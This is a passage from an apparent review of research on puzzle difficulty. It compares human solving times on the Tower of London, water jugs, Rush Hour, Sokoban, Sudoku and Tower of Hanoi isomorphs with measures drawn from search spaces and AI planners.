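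Puzzles with few constraints were easy because they had so many solutions that the program soon found one. Puzzles with many constraints were also easy, because the program quickly ran into contradictions and could rule out whole groups of possibilities. The hardest puzzles had about 85 constraints, which is close to the level, just over 75, where half of the puzzles had no solution.

A short calculation gives nearly the same location for the peak. Any complete assignment uses 45 pairs of values, one for each pair of variables. It is a solution if none of the m forbidden pairs is among them, which leaves 360 harmless constraints out of the 405. The expected number of solutions is therefore

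3¹⁰ × C(360, m) / C(405, m),

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from n. This equals one when m is about 83.

The peak in difficulty was usually explained by two competing effects of adding constraints, which remove solutions but also help with pruning. Early constraints remove solutions faster than they help with pruning, and once no solutions are left, further constraints only help with pruning. If this fully explained the peak, it should disappear among puzzles that all have the same number of solutions. Mammen and Hogg tested this with puzzles that had no solution and puzzles that had exactly one. The peak remained, at a smaller number of constraints, when they used a program that traces a contradiction back to the choices that caused it. A simpler program, which always undoes its latest choice, showed no peak on the unsolvable puzzles.

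They proposed that difficulty depends on the size of the smallest group of variables that cannot all be satisfied together. When three variables contradict one another, a good program can find the conflict quickly, but when the smallest conflict involves nine, it has to try many more combinations. In the unsolvable puzzles, the size of this group and the amount of search peaked at the same number of constraints, about 40 or 60 depending on how they generated the puzzles. Among puzzles with equal numbers of constraints, those with larger groups also took longer on average. This is a correlation in small puzzles, and search time still varied somewhat among puzzles with groups of the same size.

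Mammen and Hogg suggested that the same thing happens in puzzles that do have a solution. A wrong choice leaves an unsolvable puzzle, and the program has to establish that it is unsolvable before it can go back. The mistake adds the time this takes, just as a wrong branch in the five-state chain added more work the longer it ran before it ended.

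## What happens to people when alternatives are added or the direct route is closed?

Mammen and Hogg measured how much search a wrong choice adds in a program. Psychologists have mostly measured this effect in people with the Tower of London, a relative of the Tower of Hanoi that the neuropsychologist Tim Shallice devised in 1982 as a planning test with more finely graded levels of difficulty. Three balls of different colors sit on three pegs, which have room for three balls, two balls and one ball. The solver moves one ball at a time to turn a given start state into a given goal state. Any ball can rest on any other, so only the height of the pegs limits where a ball can go.

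The search space has 36 states, with an average of three possible moves from each. Any state can be the start and any other the goal, which gives 36 × 35 = 1,260 problems. Each comes in six versions that differ only in color, so 210 are distinct. Researchers usually graded these problems by the length of the shortest solution alone. An experimenter can test whether branches also matter by keeping that length the same and changing the branches around the solution.

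This example shows different kinds of branches. A red ball sits on top of a blue one on the tall peg, a green ball is on the middle peg, and the short peg is empty. In the goal state, red is alone on the tall peg and blue is on top of green. The shortest solution takes three moves: red to the short peg, blue onto green, red back to the tall peg. There are four possible first moves, and three are wrong. Two of these move the green ball, which is already where it belongs, and few people would consider them for long. The third puts red on top of green. This uncovers blue, as the right move does, but it fills the peg that blue has to go to, so the solution takes four moves in total.

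### More moves to choose from

Ward and Allport (1997), in *Planning and Problem solving Using the Five disc Tower of London Task*, used a bigger version with five disks and pegs of equal height. They asked people to work out the whole solution first and then carry it out as fast as they could, which separates planning time from moving time. They were interested in subgoal moves, which the solution needs but which do not put a disk in its final place. Red's move to the short peg in the example above is a subgoal move.

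Ward and Allport found that errors and planning time rose steadily with the number of "chunks" of subgoal moves, where a chunk is a run of such moves between the same two pegs. Moving two disks out of the way, one after the other, from one peg to another counts as one chunk. This is consistent with Tower of Hanoi solvers who think of moving a pile as a single step. Planning also took longer when Ward and Allport increased the number of competing choices at critical steps. When people planned as they went along, the timing of individual moves suggested the same bottleneck, choosing one action from several candidates.

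In *Deconstructing the tower of London*, Carder, Handley and Perfect (2004) showed participants a single move and asked them to decide quickly whether it was correct. In the first experiment, people took longer when the disk still needed more moves to reach its final place. A later analysis of the data suggested that the number of other legal moves had a separate effect. Because that pattern could have been a coincidence, Carder and colleagues deliberately varied both factors in a second experiment and found that both had an effect. In a third experiment, both effects persisted as people became familiar with the task.

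In her doctoral thesis, *Deconstructing the Tower of London*, Carder-Gilbert (2004) found that the same two factors also predicted planning time, execution time and accuracy when people solved whole problems instead of judging someone else's move. She described the factors as a breadth search and a depth search, which correspond to b and d in the formula for a uniform tree. Older adults had particular trouble with the number of alternatives.

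These experiments come closest to showing that extra branches by themselves slow people down, but they don't show that people examine every branch. Carder-Gilbert argued that the number of alternatives puts a load on inhibition, the ability to hold back a response. People only need to hold back from moves that appeal to them, so on this account some of the extra moves must have been tempting, though counting the moves doesn't show how many were.

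### Branches that look like progress

Kaller's group at the University of Freiburg looked at tempting branches directly. Kaller, Unterrainer and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of problem structure on planning*, gave 48 students problems that all took three moves and had only one shortest solution. They kept the problems short so that memory would play as small a part as possible, and varied three things:

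- **The order of the goals.** If the goal is a single pile, the bottom ball obviously has to go in first. If the goal has one ball on each peg, it gives no hint about the order.
- **The need for a subgoal.** Some solutions put a ball in its final place with every move, so hill climbing is enough. Others begin with a move that only clears the way.
- **A suboptimal alternative.** Some problems had a route like the one that puts red on green, which still reaches the goal but needs one or two extra moves.

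All three affected how long the students thought before their first move. Every problem had a depth of three, so solution length cannot explain these effects.

*Planning in Parkinson's disease* (McKinlay, Kaller and colleagues, 2008) gives an idea of how much a suboptimal alternative matters. The study tested 30 patients and 30 healthy people matched for age and estimated intelligence. In one part of the experiment, the problems had no suboptimal alternatives and the goal was always a single pile. The healthy group solved 100 percent of the three-move problems, 92 percent of the four-move problems and 94 percent of the five-move problems in the minimum number of moves, and the patients did about as well. Going from four moves to five made no difference to either group.

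In another part of the experiment, every problem took five moves and also had a suboptimal alternative. McKinlay and colleagues compared problems from the two parts that matched in length, form of goal, and number of preparatory moves. On a scale from 0 to 1, the effect size was 0.61 for having a suboptimal alternative and 0.28 for needing two preparatory moves at the start instead of one. The comparison is less secure than a planned test because it comes from a footnote and uses problems from two parts of the experiment, but the effect is very large.

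The alternatives hurt both groups' performance equally. The patients did worse than the other group only when the goal gave little information about the order of the moves. McKinlay and colleagues suggest that participants had not planned complete solutions, even though the screen showed how many moves were required. Participants seem to have started as soon as they saw a way to get one ball into place, which in these problems could be the wrong way.

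What if the solution gets longer as well? Zook (2005), in *Examining Component Processes of Performance on the Tower of London*, tested 51 students on five-move and six-move problems. A third of the problems began with a conflict move, which leads away from the goal, and a third had more than two suboptimal routes. The rest had no conflict move and one suboptimal route at most. The students solved this many out of four, on average:

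| | Five moves | Six moves |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict move, at most one suboptimal route | 2.04 | 2.10 |
| Conflict move first | 2.39 | 1.65 |
| More than two suboptimal routes | 2.08 | 1.25 |

Neither the sixth move nor the extra routes lowered the students' score alone, but together they cut it from about half to less than a third. The uniform tree predicts a roughly similar pattern for the number of states. The solver who never goes back, by contrast, would have scored lower after either change alone.

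The pattern comes from only four problems in each cell, though, and the six-move problems were not longer versions of the five-move ones. The surprisingly high score for five-move problems with a conflict move suggests that the peculiarities of individual problems affected the results.

In *Reviewing the impact of problem structure on planning* (2011), Kaller and three co-authors concluded that the minimum number of moves is too coarse a measure of difficulty and sometimes misleading. They proposed describing each problem by several features, including the number and kind of optimal and suboptimal routes, the number of preparatory moves, and how clearly the goal reveals the order of the moves. They also released TowerTool, a program that computes these features, which researchers can use to keep tempting branches out of an experiment. The brain-imaging study *Voluntary action as problem-solving*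 used it to choose 72 problems with one shortest solution and no detours or dead ends.

Psychologists still disagree about what the test measures, even with better control over the problems. According to *Two Markov Solution Process Models for the Assessment of Planning*, some think it measures high-level control of thought, while others think it measures a lower-level kind of planning or the demands on working memory.

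### Moves that look like a step back

People are most tempted by a wrong branch when the right one seems to lead away from the goal. Some other puzzles require such counterintuitive moves, but they are rare in the Tower of London. Kaller and colleagues counted a move as counterintuitive if it takes a ball out of its final place, and found such moves in only about 4.3 percent of the problems.

In one common water-jug puzzle, a large jug holds eight pints and is full, and two empty jugs hold five and three. The solver has to end up with four pints in each of the two larger jugs. The jugs have no markings, so each pour has to continue until one jug is empty or the other is full. Suppose the solver judges progress by how far the two larger jugs are from four pints each, adding the two differences together. This is the shortest solution:

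| Pour | Large jug | Middle jug | Small jug | Distance from goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 6 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

One pour brings the solver within two pints of the goal, and the next three lead steadily away from it. The fourth pour is the hardest because three of the four legal choices return to earlier states, and two of those states look much closer to the goal than the correct one does.

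In 1976 Atwood and Polson published a model of how people solve puzzles of this kind. Carder, Handley and Perfect (2008), in *Counterintuitive and alternative moves choice in the Water Jug task*, later tested whether alternatives affect people in these puzzles as they do in the Tower of London. People again judged quickly whether a move was correct. In two experiments, the researchers varied whether the move was intuitive or counterintuitive and how many other moves were available. The results suggested that people judge a move largely by how it looks, but also consider the alternatives that aren't redundant. If a redundant move is one that only leads back to an earlier state, then the correct move is the only non-redundant one at the fourth pour in the table, and the difficulty there comes from how that move looks.

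River-crossing puzzles show this more clearly. In one, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two. The search space has only 16 states, and from the third crossing to the ninth they form a single line, so the solver can only go on or go back. After five crossings, two missionaries and two cannibals are on the far bank. Someone has to return with the boat, but if one person goes alone, the cannibals will outnumber the missionaries on one of the banks. That leaves two legal moves. One sends back the two missionaries who have just arrived, which undoes the last crossing. The other sends back one missionary and one cannibal. This is the right move, but it reduces the number of people on the far bank from four to two, while every earlier return trip on the shortest route took back only one person.

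Kaller and colleagues note that research on water jugs and on a version of this puzzle with hobbits and orcs found that counterintuitive moves make problems harder. In the river crossing, the number of branches cannot explain why the counterintuitive move is hard, because that move is the only new branch available. Anyone who judges a state by how many people are across will find the move a sticking point.

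Jeffries, Polson and colleagues (1977), in *A process model for Missionaries-Cannibals and other river-crossing problems*, extended Atwood and Polson's water-jug model to four river-crossing puzzles with different stories but the same map of legal moves. The story didn't affect how many legal moves people needed, but it greatly affected how many illegal moves they tried. The extended model accounts for both results by combining means-ends analysis with assumptions about memory and a process for noticing illegal moves. Its fit to both water-jug and river-crossing puzzles is good evidence that people choose moves in a similar way in each.

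### AI planners as models of human planning time

If people searched the way programs do, the number of states a program explores should predict how long people think. Zhang, Lipovetzky and Kemp (2023), in *Comparing AI Planning Algorithms with Humans on the Tower of London Task*, tested this on all 117 problems from an earlier study, whose shortest solutions take four to seven moves. Each of 239 people solved 39 of them. Zhang and colleagues told one group to form a complete plan before the first move, and gave them feedback on whether each solution was the shortest. The other group only had to solve the problems.

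People instructed to plan took about 11 seconds longer on the first move than the other group, and their solutions were 1.16 moves shorter on average. Their first move was on a shortest route 62 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the other group.

The planners ranged from breadth-first search to programs that search a fixed number of moves ahead. Most used the number of balls not yet in place as their heuristic. The most interesting planner used adaptive lookahead, which keeps searching until the best first move is clearly ahead of the second best. It should search longest when two moves look almost equally good, which is the situation a suboptimal alternative creates.

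This planner predicted people's first moves best in both groups. The next best was a planner that looks four moves ahead for the people who had to plan, and one that looks three ahead for the others, a hint that the first group thought further ahead. The results for thinking time were less tidy. In the table, 0 marks the best predictor in each column and higher numbers mean a worse fit. (A* is a search that always continues from the state with the lowest total of moves made and balls out of place.)

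| Predictor | Had to plan first | Free to start |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive lookahead | 0 | 87 |
| A* search | 4 | 83 |
| Breadth-first search | 38 | 101 |
| Length of the shortest solution | 47 | 114 |
| How many balls can move at the start | 584 | 0 |

When people had to plan the whole solution before moving, the amount of search predicted their thinking time quite well, and even plain breadth-first search predicted it better than the length of the solution did. When they were free to start moving before they had a full plan, the best predictor was whether the balls began in one pile, with only the top ball free to move, or on two or three pegs, which is a rough measure of the number of possible first moves. The length of the shortest solution was the worst predictor. People who are free to start seem to consider their immediate choices and leave most of the search for later.

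Even the best predictors left much unexplained. In the group that was free to start, no planner or measure explained any individual's times well. Two years earlier, Kemp, Zhang and Lipovetzky had found in *Using General AI Planner to Understand Human Problem-Solving on Tower of London* (2021) that no standard planner reproduced all the known effects of problem structure on people. They suggested that people use both local features of a problem, such as the moves available now, and global ones.

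### When a familiar method stops working

In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins studied what people do when a solution they have learned no longer works. He also used water jugs, but solvers could fill and empty them freely. Only one method works in the training puzzles. For example, with jugs of 21, 127 and 3 pints and a target of 100, the solver fills the second jug, then pours from it to fill the first jug once and the third twice (127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100).

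After several puzzles of this kind, people get some that also have a shortcut. For jugs of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20, the old recipe still works, but so does 23 − 3. In the last puzzles, such as jugs of 28, 76 and 3 with a target of 25, the recipe gives 42 and only the short method, 28 − 3, works. Ninomiya, Iwata and colleagues (2023) report in *Does the finder of alternatives intentionally seek information* that, in Luchins's work, people who had learned the recipe discovered the short method less often and more slowly than people who had not, whether or not the recipe still worked. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect, from the German word for a mental set.

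Training changes which part of the search space people look at. The space is the same for trained and untrained people, and the short method is no harder to carry out after training. An exhaustive breadth-first solver would find the short method before the recipe, because it has fewer steps.

Ninomiya and colleagues gave people puzzles with five jars whose capacities appeared only when a person pointed at them with the mouse. Nine training puzzles taught the formula C − D − E. In the next thirty, C − A worked too, and in the last two, C − A worked but the trained formula did not. Of the 90 people in the analysis, 27 found the shorter formula during the thirty puzzles, after about nine on average, and 63 did not. The analysis left out 17 people who were not using the trained formula just before the point of comparison, so the true share of finders may be higher. It also left out five people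 who typed the trained formula on the final puzzle, where it was plainly impossible because jar C was smaller than jar D.

At first, both groups spent about 30 percent of their pointing on jars A and B, which the trained formula does not use. In the two puzzles before the discovery, the finders looked at those jars far more than the others did, although the trained formula still gave them right answers. Ninomiya and colleagues add that people are more likely to find a new method when the old one fails than when it still works. Closing a route may therefore lead people to a better one they would otherwise have missed.

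Ramesh, Ramesh and colleagues (2012), in *Obstacles Incentivize Human Learning*, repeatedly closed routes on a much larger map. Players solved word ladders, changing one letter at a time to get from one word to another, such as from TOY to KID by way of TON, TAN, PAN, PAT, SAT, SIT and KIT. The map had up to 967 three-letter words, and each player used only the ones they knew. The screen listed every word the player could move to next. Players soon settled on a few favorite words and routed most of their ladders through them, much as newcomers to a city go by way of landmarks.

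After 55 practice games, nine players went through five phases of forty games. Before each phase, the experimenters blocked the four words that the player had used most. The first blockage slowed everyone down sharply. After that, each player got faster from one phase to the next, and by the fifth phase the average game took less than half as long as in the first. Five other players played about the same number of games with nothing blocked. They visited 40 percent of the words on their maps, compared with 73 percent for the players whose words were blocked. They also kept using their favorite words even when a shorter ladder was available.

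Practice may explain the faster times, since Ramesh and colleagues give no comparison times for the five players without blockages. The difference in exploration is harder to dismiss, even with such small groups, because no player in the unblocked group visited more than 43 percent of the words and no player in the blocked group visited fewer than 68 percent. Ramesh and colleagues calculated that about 64 words would have been enough to get around the blockages, but players in the blocked group visited about 330. They took this as a sign that obstacles lead people to learn more than they need, but players may have visited some of those words only because they were lost.

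## Do the size and branching of a puzzle predict how long people take?

The Tower of London experiments compared small sets of problems that differed in features the experimenters had chosen. Puzzle websites allow a broader test, because researchers can record how long people take to solve each of a hundred ordinary puzzles and check which properties of the search space are associated with longer times.

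Jarušek and Pelánek (2011), in *What Determines Difficulty of Transport Puzzles?*, studied this with three games on their own website, where several hundred people spent more than 400 hours on the puzzles. In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes through a small maze onto target squares. In Rush Hour, the player clears a way out for one vehicle in a crowded six-by-six parking lot, where cars and trucks can move only forward or backward. In the Replacement puzzle, the player turns one string of symbols into another by applying three rules, one of which might allow AB to become BBA wherever it occurs.

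| | Sokoban | Rush Hour | Replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of puzzles | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| States per puzzle | 3,000–36,000 | 600–80,000 | 10–120 |
| Median time, easiest puzzle | 28 seconds | 15 seconds | 34 seconds |
| Median time, hardest puzzle | 56 minutes | 11 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Rank correlation between time and shortest solution | 0.41 | 0.90 | 0.21 |

A rank correlation compares two orderings, here the puzzles ranked from quickest to slowest to solve and from shortest to longest solution. It is 1 if the orderings match and about 0 if they are unrelated.

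The size of the search space had no significant correlation with solving time. A typical Replacement puzzle had a far smaller search space than a typical Rush Hour puzzle, but both took about two minutes to solve. The length of the shortest solution predicted the order of difficulty very well in Rush Hour, but only moderately in Sokoban and hardly at all in the Replacement puzzle.

Nobody supervised the players, and the times include only successful attempts. Still, difficulty seems to be a stable property of a puzzle. In *What makes people think a puzzle is fun to solve?*, Chu, Zheng and Fan asked 126 people to rate the difficulty of Sokoban puzzles, and the average ratings were highly consistent between two halves of the group (0.82, where 1 is perfect).

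### Two maps of the same size

Jarušek and Pelánek suspected that the shape of the search space mattered more than its size. They drew two search spaces with the same number of states and moves and the same distance from start to goal. In the first, every path leads to the goal, but in the second, the solver has to find the right sequence, and each wrong move makes the route much longer.

A smaller pair of maps shows how large the difference can be. All the moves are one-way, S is the start and G is the goal:

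- **Forgiving map:** S leads to A or B. A and B each lead to C or D. C and D lead to G.
- **Unforgiving map:** S leads to P or X, P leads to Q or Y, and Q leads to G or back to S. X and Y lead only to S.

Both maps have six states, eight moves and a shortest solution of three moves. Their branching is also the same, with two moves available in three of the states and one in two others. A solver who chooses at random always finishes the forgiving map in three moves, but needs an average of twenty for the unforgiving one.

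### A walker that moves partly at random

The website's records showed that people wander at the beginning of a puzzle and move more directly toward the goal later. Jarušek and Pelánek built a simulated walker that behaves in this way. At each step, it works as follows:

1. Find d, the number of moves from the present state to the nearest goal.
2. Give every available move a score of d.
3. Add a bonus, B, to the score of each move that leads closer to the goal.
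4. Choose a move at random, with chances in proportion to the scores.

Suppose the bonus B is 25 and one of three available moves leads closer to the goal. Forty moves from the goal, the scores are 65, 40 and 40, so the walker makes the right move 45 percent of the time. Ten moves away, the scores are 35, 10 and 10, and the chance rises to 64 percent. Two moves away, it is 87 percent. With no bonus, the chance would be one in three at every distance.

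Sokoban and the Replacement puzzle also have dead ends, states from which the goal can't be reached. The researchers based the walker's rules for these on how people had played. Players were good at avoiding dead ends in Sokoban, so the Sokoban walker never enters one. The Replacement walker does enter them, and starts again when it has no moves left or reaches the same dead end a second time.

The predicted difficulty of a puzzle is the average number of steps the walker takes over 1,000 runs. Its rank correlation with people's times was 0.90 for Rush Hour, 0.61 for Sokoban and 0.49 for the Replacement puzzle. For Rush Hour, the walker predicted times no better than solution length did, but it was clearly better for the other two. The best value of B was around 25 in all three games. Jarušek and Pelánek asked whether this reflects something general about people or is a coincidence, but three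 games are too few to tell.

The walker also knows the exact distance to the goal from every state, which no player does. Jarušek and Pelánek presented it as a simulation of behavior, not of thinking. It can show that people are likely to get lost on a particular map, but not how they tell a good move from a bad one.

The researchers suggested three reasons why solution length was enough to predict solving times in Rush Hour. The Rush Hour puzzles may have differed more from one another, which makes them easier to rank. Players may also find it easier to picture the next position in Rush Hour, which would help them plan ahead. Finally, every move in Rush Hour is reversible, while many in the other two games are not. This last reason is less convincing for Sokoban, because the website gave players a button to undo their moves.

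### What made the Sokoban puzzles hard

Jarušek and Pelánek (2010), in *Human Problem Solving: Sokoban Case Study*, had already tried a longer list of measures on the 35 Sokoban puzzles. Solving time had a rank correlation of −0.07 with the number of states and −0.36 with the average number of moves that keep the puzzle solvable, so if branching had any effect, puzzles with more such moves were slightly easier. With only 35 puzzles, the study could have missed a weak effect. By the usual approximation, a measured correlation of −0.07 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.3. But the data rule out the strong relationship that one would expect if people searched exhaustively.

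The number of counterintuitive moves predicted solving time better, at 0.69. Jarušek and Pelánek defined these as moves on the shortest solution that increase the total distance between the boxes and their targets.

The best measure, at 0.82, was how easily a puzzle splits into parts. The researchers divided the four boxes into two pairs and counted any unbroken run of pushes within one pair as a single step. They looked for the pairing and solution with the fewest steps. One puzzle needed only two steps, because a player can deal with one pair of boxes and then the other, and its median time was three minutes. Another needed seven, because the player has to keep switching between the pairs, and it took nearly 54 minutes.

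On average, 73.8 percent of the states in a Sokoban puzzle were dead, meaning players could no longer win from them, but players spent only 14.5 percent of their time in these states. They either avoided dead states or soon noticed them. They often spent a long time just before a narrow passage in the map of states, and usually finished quickly once they were through it. But a measure of how narrow the passage was did not predict difficulty, since some narrow passages are easy to find.

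These findings have influenced how programs rate puzzles. *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (Baghal, 2026) rated computer-generated puzzles by the number of states a solving program explores before it succeeds, rather than by the size of the puzzle's state space. This rating measures a program's effort, and Baghal did not test it on people.

### The small part of the map that players visit

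In *Why Is This So Hard?*, Bockholt and Zweig (2015) computed the complete search spaces of 173 Rush Hour boards and compared them with the manufacturer's five levels of difficulty. They also had 74 people each play at least six of 24 selected boards, and recorded their times, moves and difficulty ratings.

Of the structural measures, only the length of the shortest solution predicted difficulty. The number of states, the average number of moves per state, the share of moves that lead closer to the goal, the number of shortest solutions and the number of cars did not. The manufacturer may have used solution length to set the difficulty levels, but the players' own ratings gave the same result.

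The number of counterintuitive moves also failed as a predictor, although it had worked for Sokoban. In *Automated Puzzle Difficulty Estimation*, van Kreveld, Löffler and Mutser (2015) used players' ratings to develop a difficulty formula for the puzzle game Move and two other games. Utrecht University's page for the project, *Puzzle Complexity*, lists the number of counterintuitive moves as the largest influence on difficulty in Move. Each group defined counterintuitive moves differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

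Bockholt and Zweig gave a good explanation for why a puzzle's size fails to predict how long people take. Many states in Rush Hour differ in ways that don't matter to the player. If a car can stand in any of three places without getting in the way, it triples the number of states. Three such cars multiply the number by 27 without making the puzzle any harder.

The researchers also traced players' routes. On one board, 29 players followed almost the same path through the map, although it was not necessarily the shortest. Players returned to the same states more often, sometimes many times, on the boards they rated as harder. The researchers could count these returns only after people had played, so the counts describe getting lost more than they predict it.

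In *Backward reasoning through AND/OR trees to solve problems*, Olieslagers, Bnaya and colleagues (2024) propose that people find moves to consider by starting from the goal and asking what stands in the way. If a truck blocks the red car, the player asks where the truck could go, then what blocks it there, and so on until reaching a car that can move. This produces a tree of subgoals whose tips are the moves that would contribute to the solution. The process is close to means-ends analysis, except that the tree keeps every way of removing an obstacle.

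Forty-two people each attempted up to 70 puzzles with nine cars. About 80 percent of their moves far from the goal, and about 90 percent near it, were among those at the tips of the tree. The tree contained a much smaller share of the legal moves, so chance cannot explain this. The number of legal moves was uninformative.

Olieslagers and colleagues then simulated players who work down the tree and, at each subgoal, have a small chance of giving up and moving at random. The chance that best fitted the human players averaged 7 percent. This model predicted people's moves better than one that plays at random until it is within a few moves of the goal and then plays almost perfectly. The weaker model resembles Jarušek and Pelánek's walker but switches suddenly from random to near-perfect play, so the comparison doesn't show how well the walker itself would have predicted people's moves.

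*A Structural Complexity Measure for Predicting Human Planning Performance* (Ragni, Steffenhagen and Fangmeier, 2011) reports another Rush Hour experiment, in which 20 people were given 21 boards. The total number of moves they made beyond the minimum correlated at 0.77 with the length of the shortest solution, at 0.64 with a measure of how many cars block one another, and at 0.60 with the number of cars free to move. The last two measures were summed over all the steps of the solution, so they grow as the solution gets longer, and these correlations don't show that branching has an effect of its own. Ragni and colleagues also doubted that branching captures human difficulty, since people don't apply every possible move.

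### When more options make a puzzle easier

In Sudoku, the solver fills a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit once. A program can do this by depth-first search, backing up whenever it meets a contradiction. Pelánek's *Difficulty Rating of Sudoku Puzzles* compared several measures with people's average solving times on more than 1,700 puzzles from two websites. The number of steps in such a search correlated with the times at only 0.16 on one site and 0.25 on the other, and the number of digits given at the start predicted them at least as well.

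People solving a Sudoku mostly look for a cell where only one digit can go, or a digit that has only one possible place in a row, column or box, rather than guessing. Pelánek wrote a simulated solver that uses these two techniques. When neither works, it looks for the cell where ruling out the wrong digits takes the fewest steps. The total effort of ruling out digits correlated with people's solving times at 0.68 on one site and 0.83 on the other.

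The simulation also showed how much the steps depend on one another. At some points a solver can fill any of ten cells, but at others only two, and must fill one of those before any others. Pelánek averaged the number of available cells over roughly the first 20 to 30 steps. The fewer cells were available, the longer people took, with correlations of about 0.7 in strength. This measure was especially useful for easy puzzles, which need only the two simple techniques but can still differ twofold in solving time. Combining it with the effort of ruling out digits raised the correlations to 0.74 and 0.88. *Toward a Universal Characterization of Sudoku Puzzle Difficulty* (2025) also rates puzzles with simulated human solvers, by counting how often they apply each of four techniques.

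Extra valid deductions help in Sudoku because each one leads toward the puzzle's only solution. A solver who sees ten can make any of them and will take a wrong branch only by guessing or making a mistake.

### Branches that people ignore and branches that tempt them

In the Tower of London, people slowed down when they had more alternatives and made worse choices when one of those alternatives looked like progress. The website data don't contradict this, because an average number of moves per state counts every move equally. Suppose one board has ten legal moves in each position, but only the right one seems to help. Another has five, but two seem to help, and it takes ten moves to discover that one of those two is wrong. The first board has twice the branching, yet most people would find the second harder. The moves at the tips of a subgoal tree predict what people do better than the list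 of legal moves does.

Extra moves can also make a puzzle easier. In a parking-lot puzzle, having fewer cars allows more legal moves, but it also leaves more room to get cars out of the way. Helpful and harmful branches may largely cancel out across a collection of ordinary puzzles, while an experimenter who adds only harmful branches will see their effect.

The measurements also differ in scale. A Tower of London problem has so few legal moves that a solver can easily notice an extra one, and the experiments often measured how many seconds people thought before a move. A few seconds per move would hardly show in the website data, where the hardest Sokoban puzzle took over a hundred times as long as the easiest.

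This explanation fits both kinds of evidence, but none of the website studies tested it by adding branches to a puzzle and leaving the rest unchanged. An experimenter could use subgoal trees to run such a test in Rush Hour. Some boards would get extra legal moves outside the tree and others would get misleading moves inside it, while the shortest solution stayed the same length. If the explanation is right, only the misleading moves should slow people down much.

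The Replacement puzzle would remain a problem. Its largest search space has only about 120 states, and even the walker, the better of the two predictors, left about three quarters of the variation in the ranking unexplained. Jarušek and Pelánek pointed out that the result of a move is much harder to imagine in this puzzle than in Rush Hour. A player who struggles to work out what a single rule does to a string of symbols can take minutes on a puzzle with few states.

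## Why are some problems hard although their search space is small?

The Replacement puzzle and Rush Hour differ in too many ways for a comparison to show why people take so long to solve the Replacement puzzle, which has few states. Psychologists get a cleaner comparison by writing isomorphs, which are problems that have the same states and moves and differ only in their stories or materials. If people take longer to solve one isomorph than another, the number of states, the branching and the depth cannot be the reason.

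### Two monster puzzles with one map

In 1974 John Hayes and Herbert Simon published the first of several studies of isomorphs of the three-disk Tower of Hanoi. Their puzzles involve a small, a medium and a large monster, each holding a crystal globe of the wrong size. The solver has to see to it that every monster ends up with a globe of its own size. In the Monster Move problem, the monsters hand globes to one another. In the Monster Change problem, each monster keeps its globe and the globes change size. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991), in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty*, give the rules, which in slightly simpler words are these:

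| | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| Rule 1 | Only one globe may move at a time. | Only one globe may change at a time. |
| Rule 2 | If a monster holds two globes, only the larger may move. | If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster's may change. |
| Rule 3 | A globe may not go to a monster that holds a larger one. | A globe may not change to the size of a larger monster's globe. |

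Both puzzles have the Tower's 27 states. In Monster Move, the globes are the disks and the monsters are the pegs, except that the sizes run the other way, so that the large globe moves as freely as the small disk. In Monster Change, the monsters are the disks and the three sizes are the pegs. Two globes of the same size correspond to two disks on one peg. The shortest solutions match step by step:

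| | Monster Move | Monster Change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Small monster has the large globe, medium monster the small one, large monster the medium one | Small monster has a medium globe, medium monster a large one, large monster a small one |
| 1 | Large globe goes to the large monster | Large monster's globe becomes large |
| 2 | Small globe goes to the small monster | Small monster's globe becomes small |
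| 3 | Large globe goes to the small monster | Large monster's globe becomes small |
| 4 | Medium globe goes to the medium monster | Medium monster's globe becomes medium |
| 5 | Large globe goes to the large monster | Large monster's globe becomes large |

Hayes and Simon found that people took about twice as long on average to solve the Change problems as the Move problems. In 1985 Kenneth Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon tried a wider range of isomorphs and found gaps of up to 16 to 1. The easiest was the original puzzle with disks and pegs. An exhaustive solver on a tree with two moves per state would do sixteen times as much work if the tree were about four moves deeper, but these isomorphs all have the same depth.

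### Too much to keep in mind

Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon attributed the gap to the limits of working memory. Before making a move, a solver has to check that it is legal, and some checks take up more working memory than others. The researchers showed people single moves and asked whether each was legal. In the Move problem, people were quick to compare two globes held by one monster, as Rule 2 requires, but slower to compare globes held by two monsters, as Rule 3 requires, presumably because they had to remember one size while looking at the other. The Change problem is harder still, because the solver has to imagine the globe at its new size and then compare it with a real one.

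These checks predicted the isomorphs' order of difficulty, but differed too little to explain the wide differences in solution times. Planning seems to explain the gap. People's attempts had two phases. In the first, they moved slowly, broke rules, and ended up as far from the goal as they had started. Then, in the last minute or so, they moved quickly to the solution with almost no errors, at about the same speed in every isomorph.

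Solvers paused longer before the first and third of the last five moves than before the others. This fits planning in pairs, because in the solutions in the table, move 1 clears the way for move 2, move 3 clears the way for move 4, and move 5 needs no preparation. There was no sign of such pairs in the first phase, even in states that called for one. Kotovsky and his colleagues concluded that the rules took up so much memory at first that people could not plan even two moves ahead until practice had made the rules easy to remember.

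Kotovsky and Kushmerick turned this explanation into a simulation whose working memory holds about five items. Subgoals, imagined globes, their locations and the current rule all take up this space. At first, a rule takes up three or four items in the Move problem and four or five in the Change problem. When the simulation breaks a rule, it is shown the rule again, as people were, and may learn it. A learned rule takes up only one item.

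The simulation chose among the possible moves in much the same proportions as people did, with an average correlation of 0.70, compared with 0.44 for a program that moved at random. The simulation also went through the same two phases as people. But the researchers gave it a 60 percent chance of learning a rule after each mistake in the Move problem and only 30 percent in the Change problem, so they built in part of the difference in difficulty they wanted to explain.

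More direct evidence comes from their records of people solving two Move problems and two Change problems, with different starting states. On average, people made 15.5 legal moves in each kind, but they made 12 illegal moves in the Change problems and 8.5 in the Move problems. In these data, then, people made as many legal moves through the search space in the harder puzzle but broke the rules more often.

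### What people already know about the action

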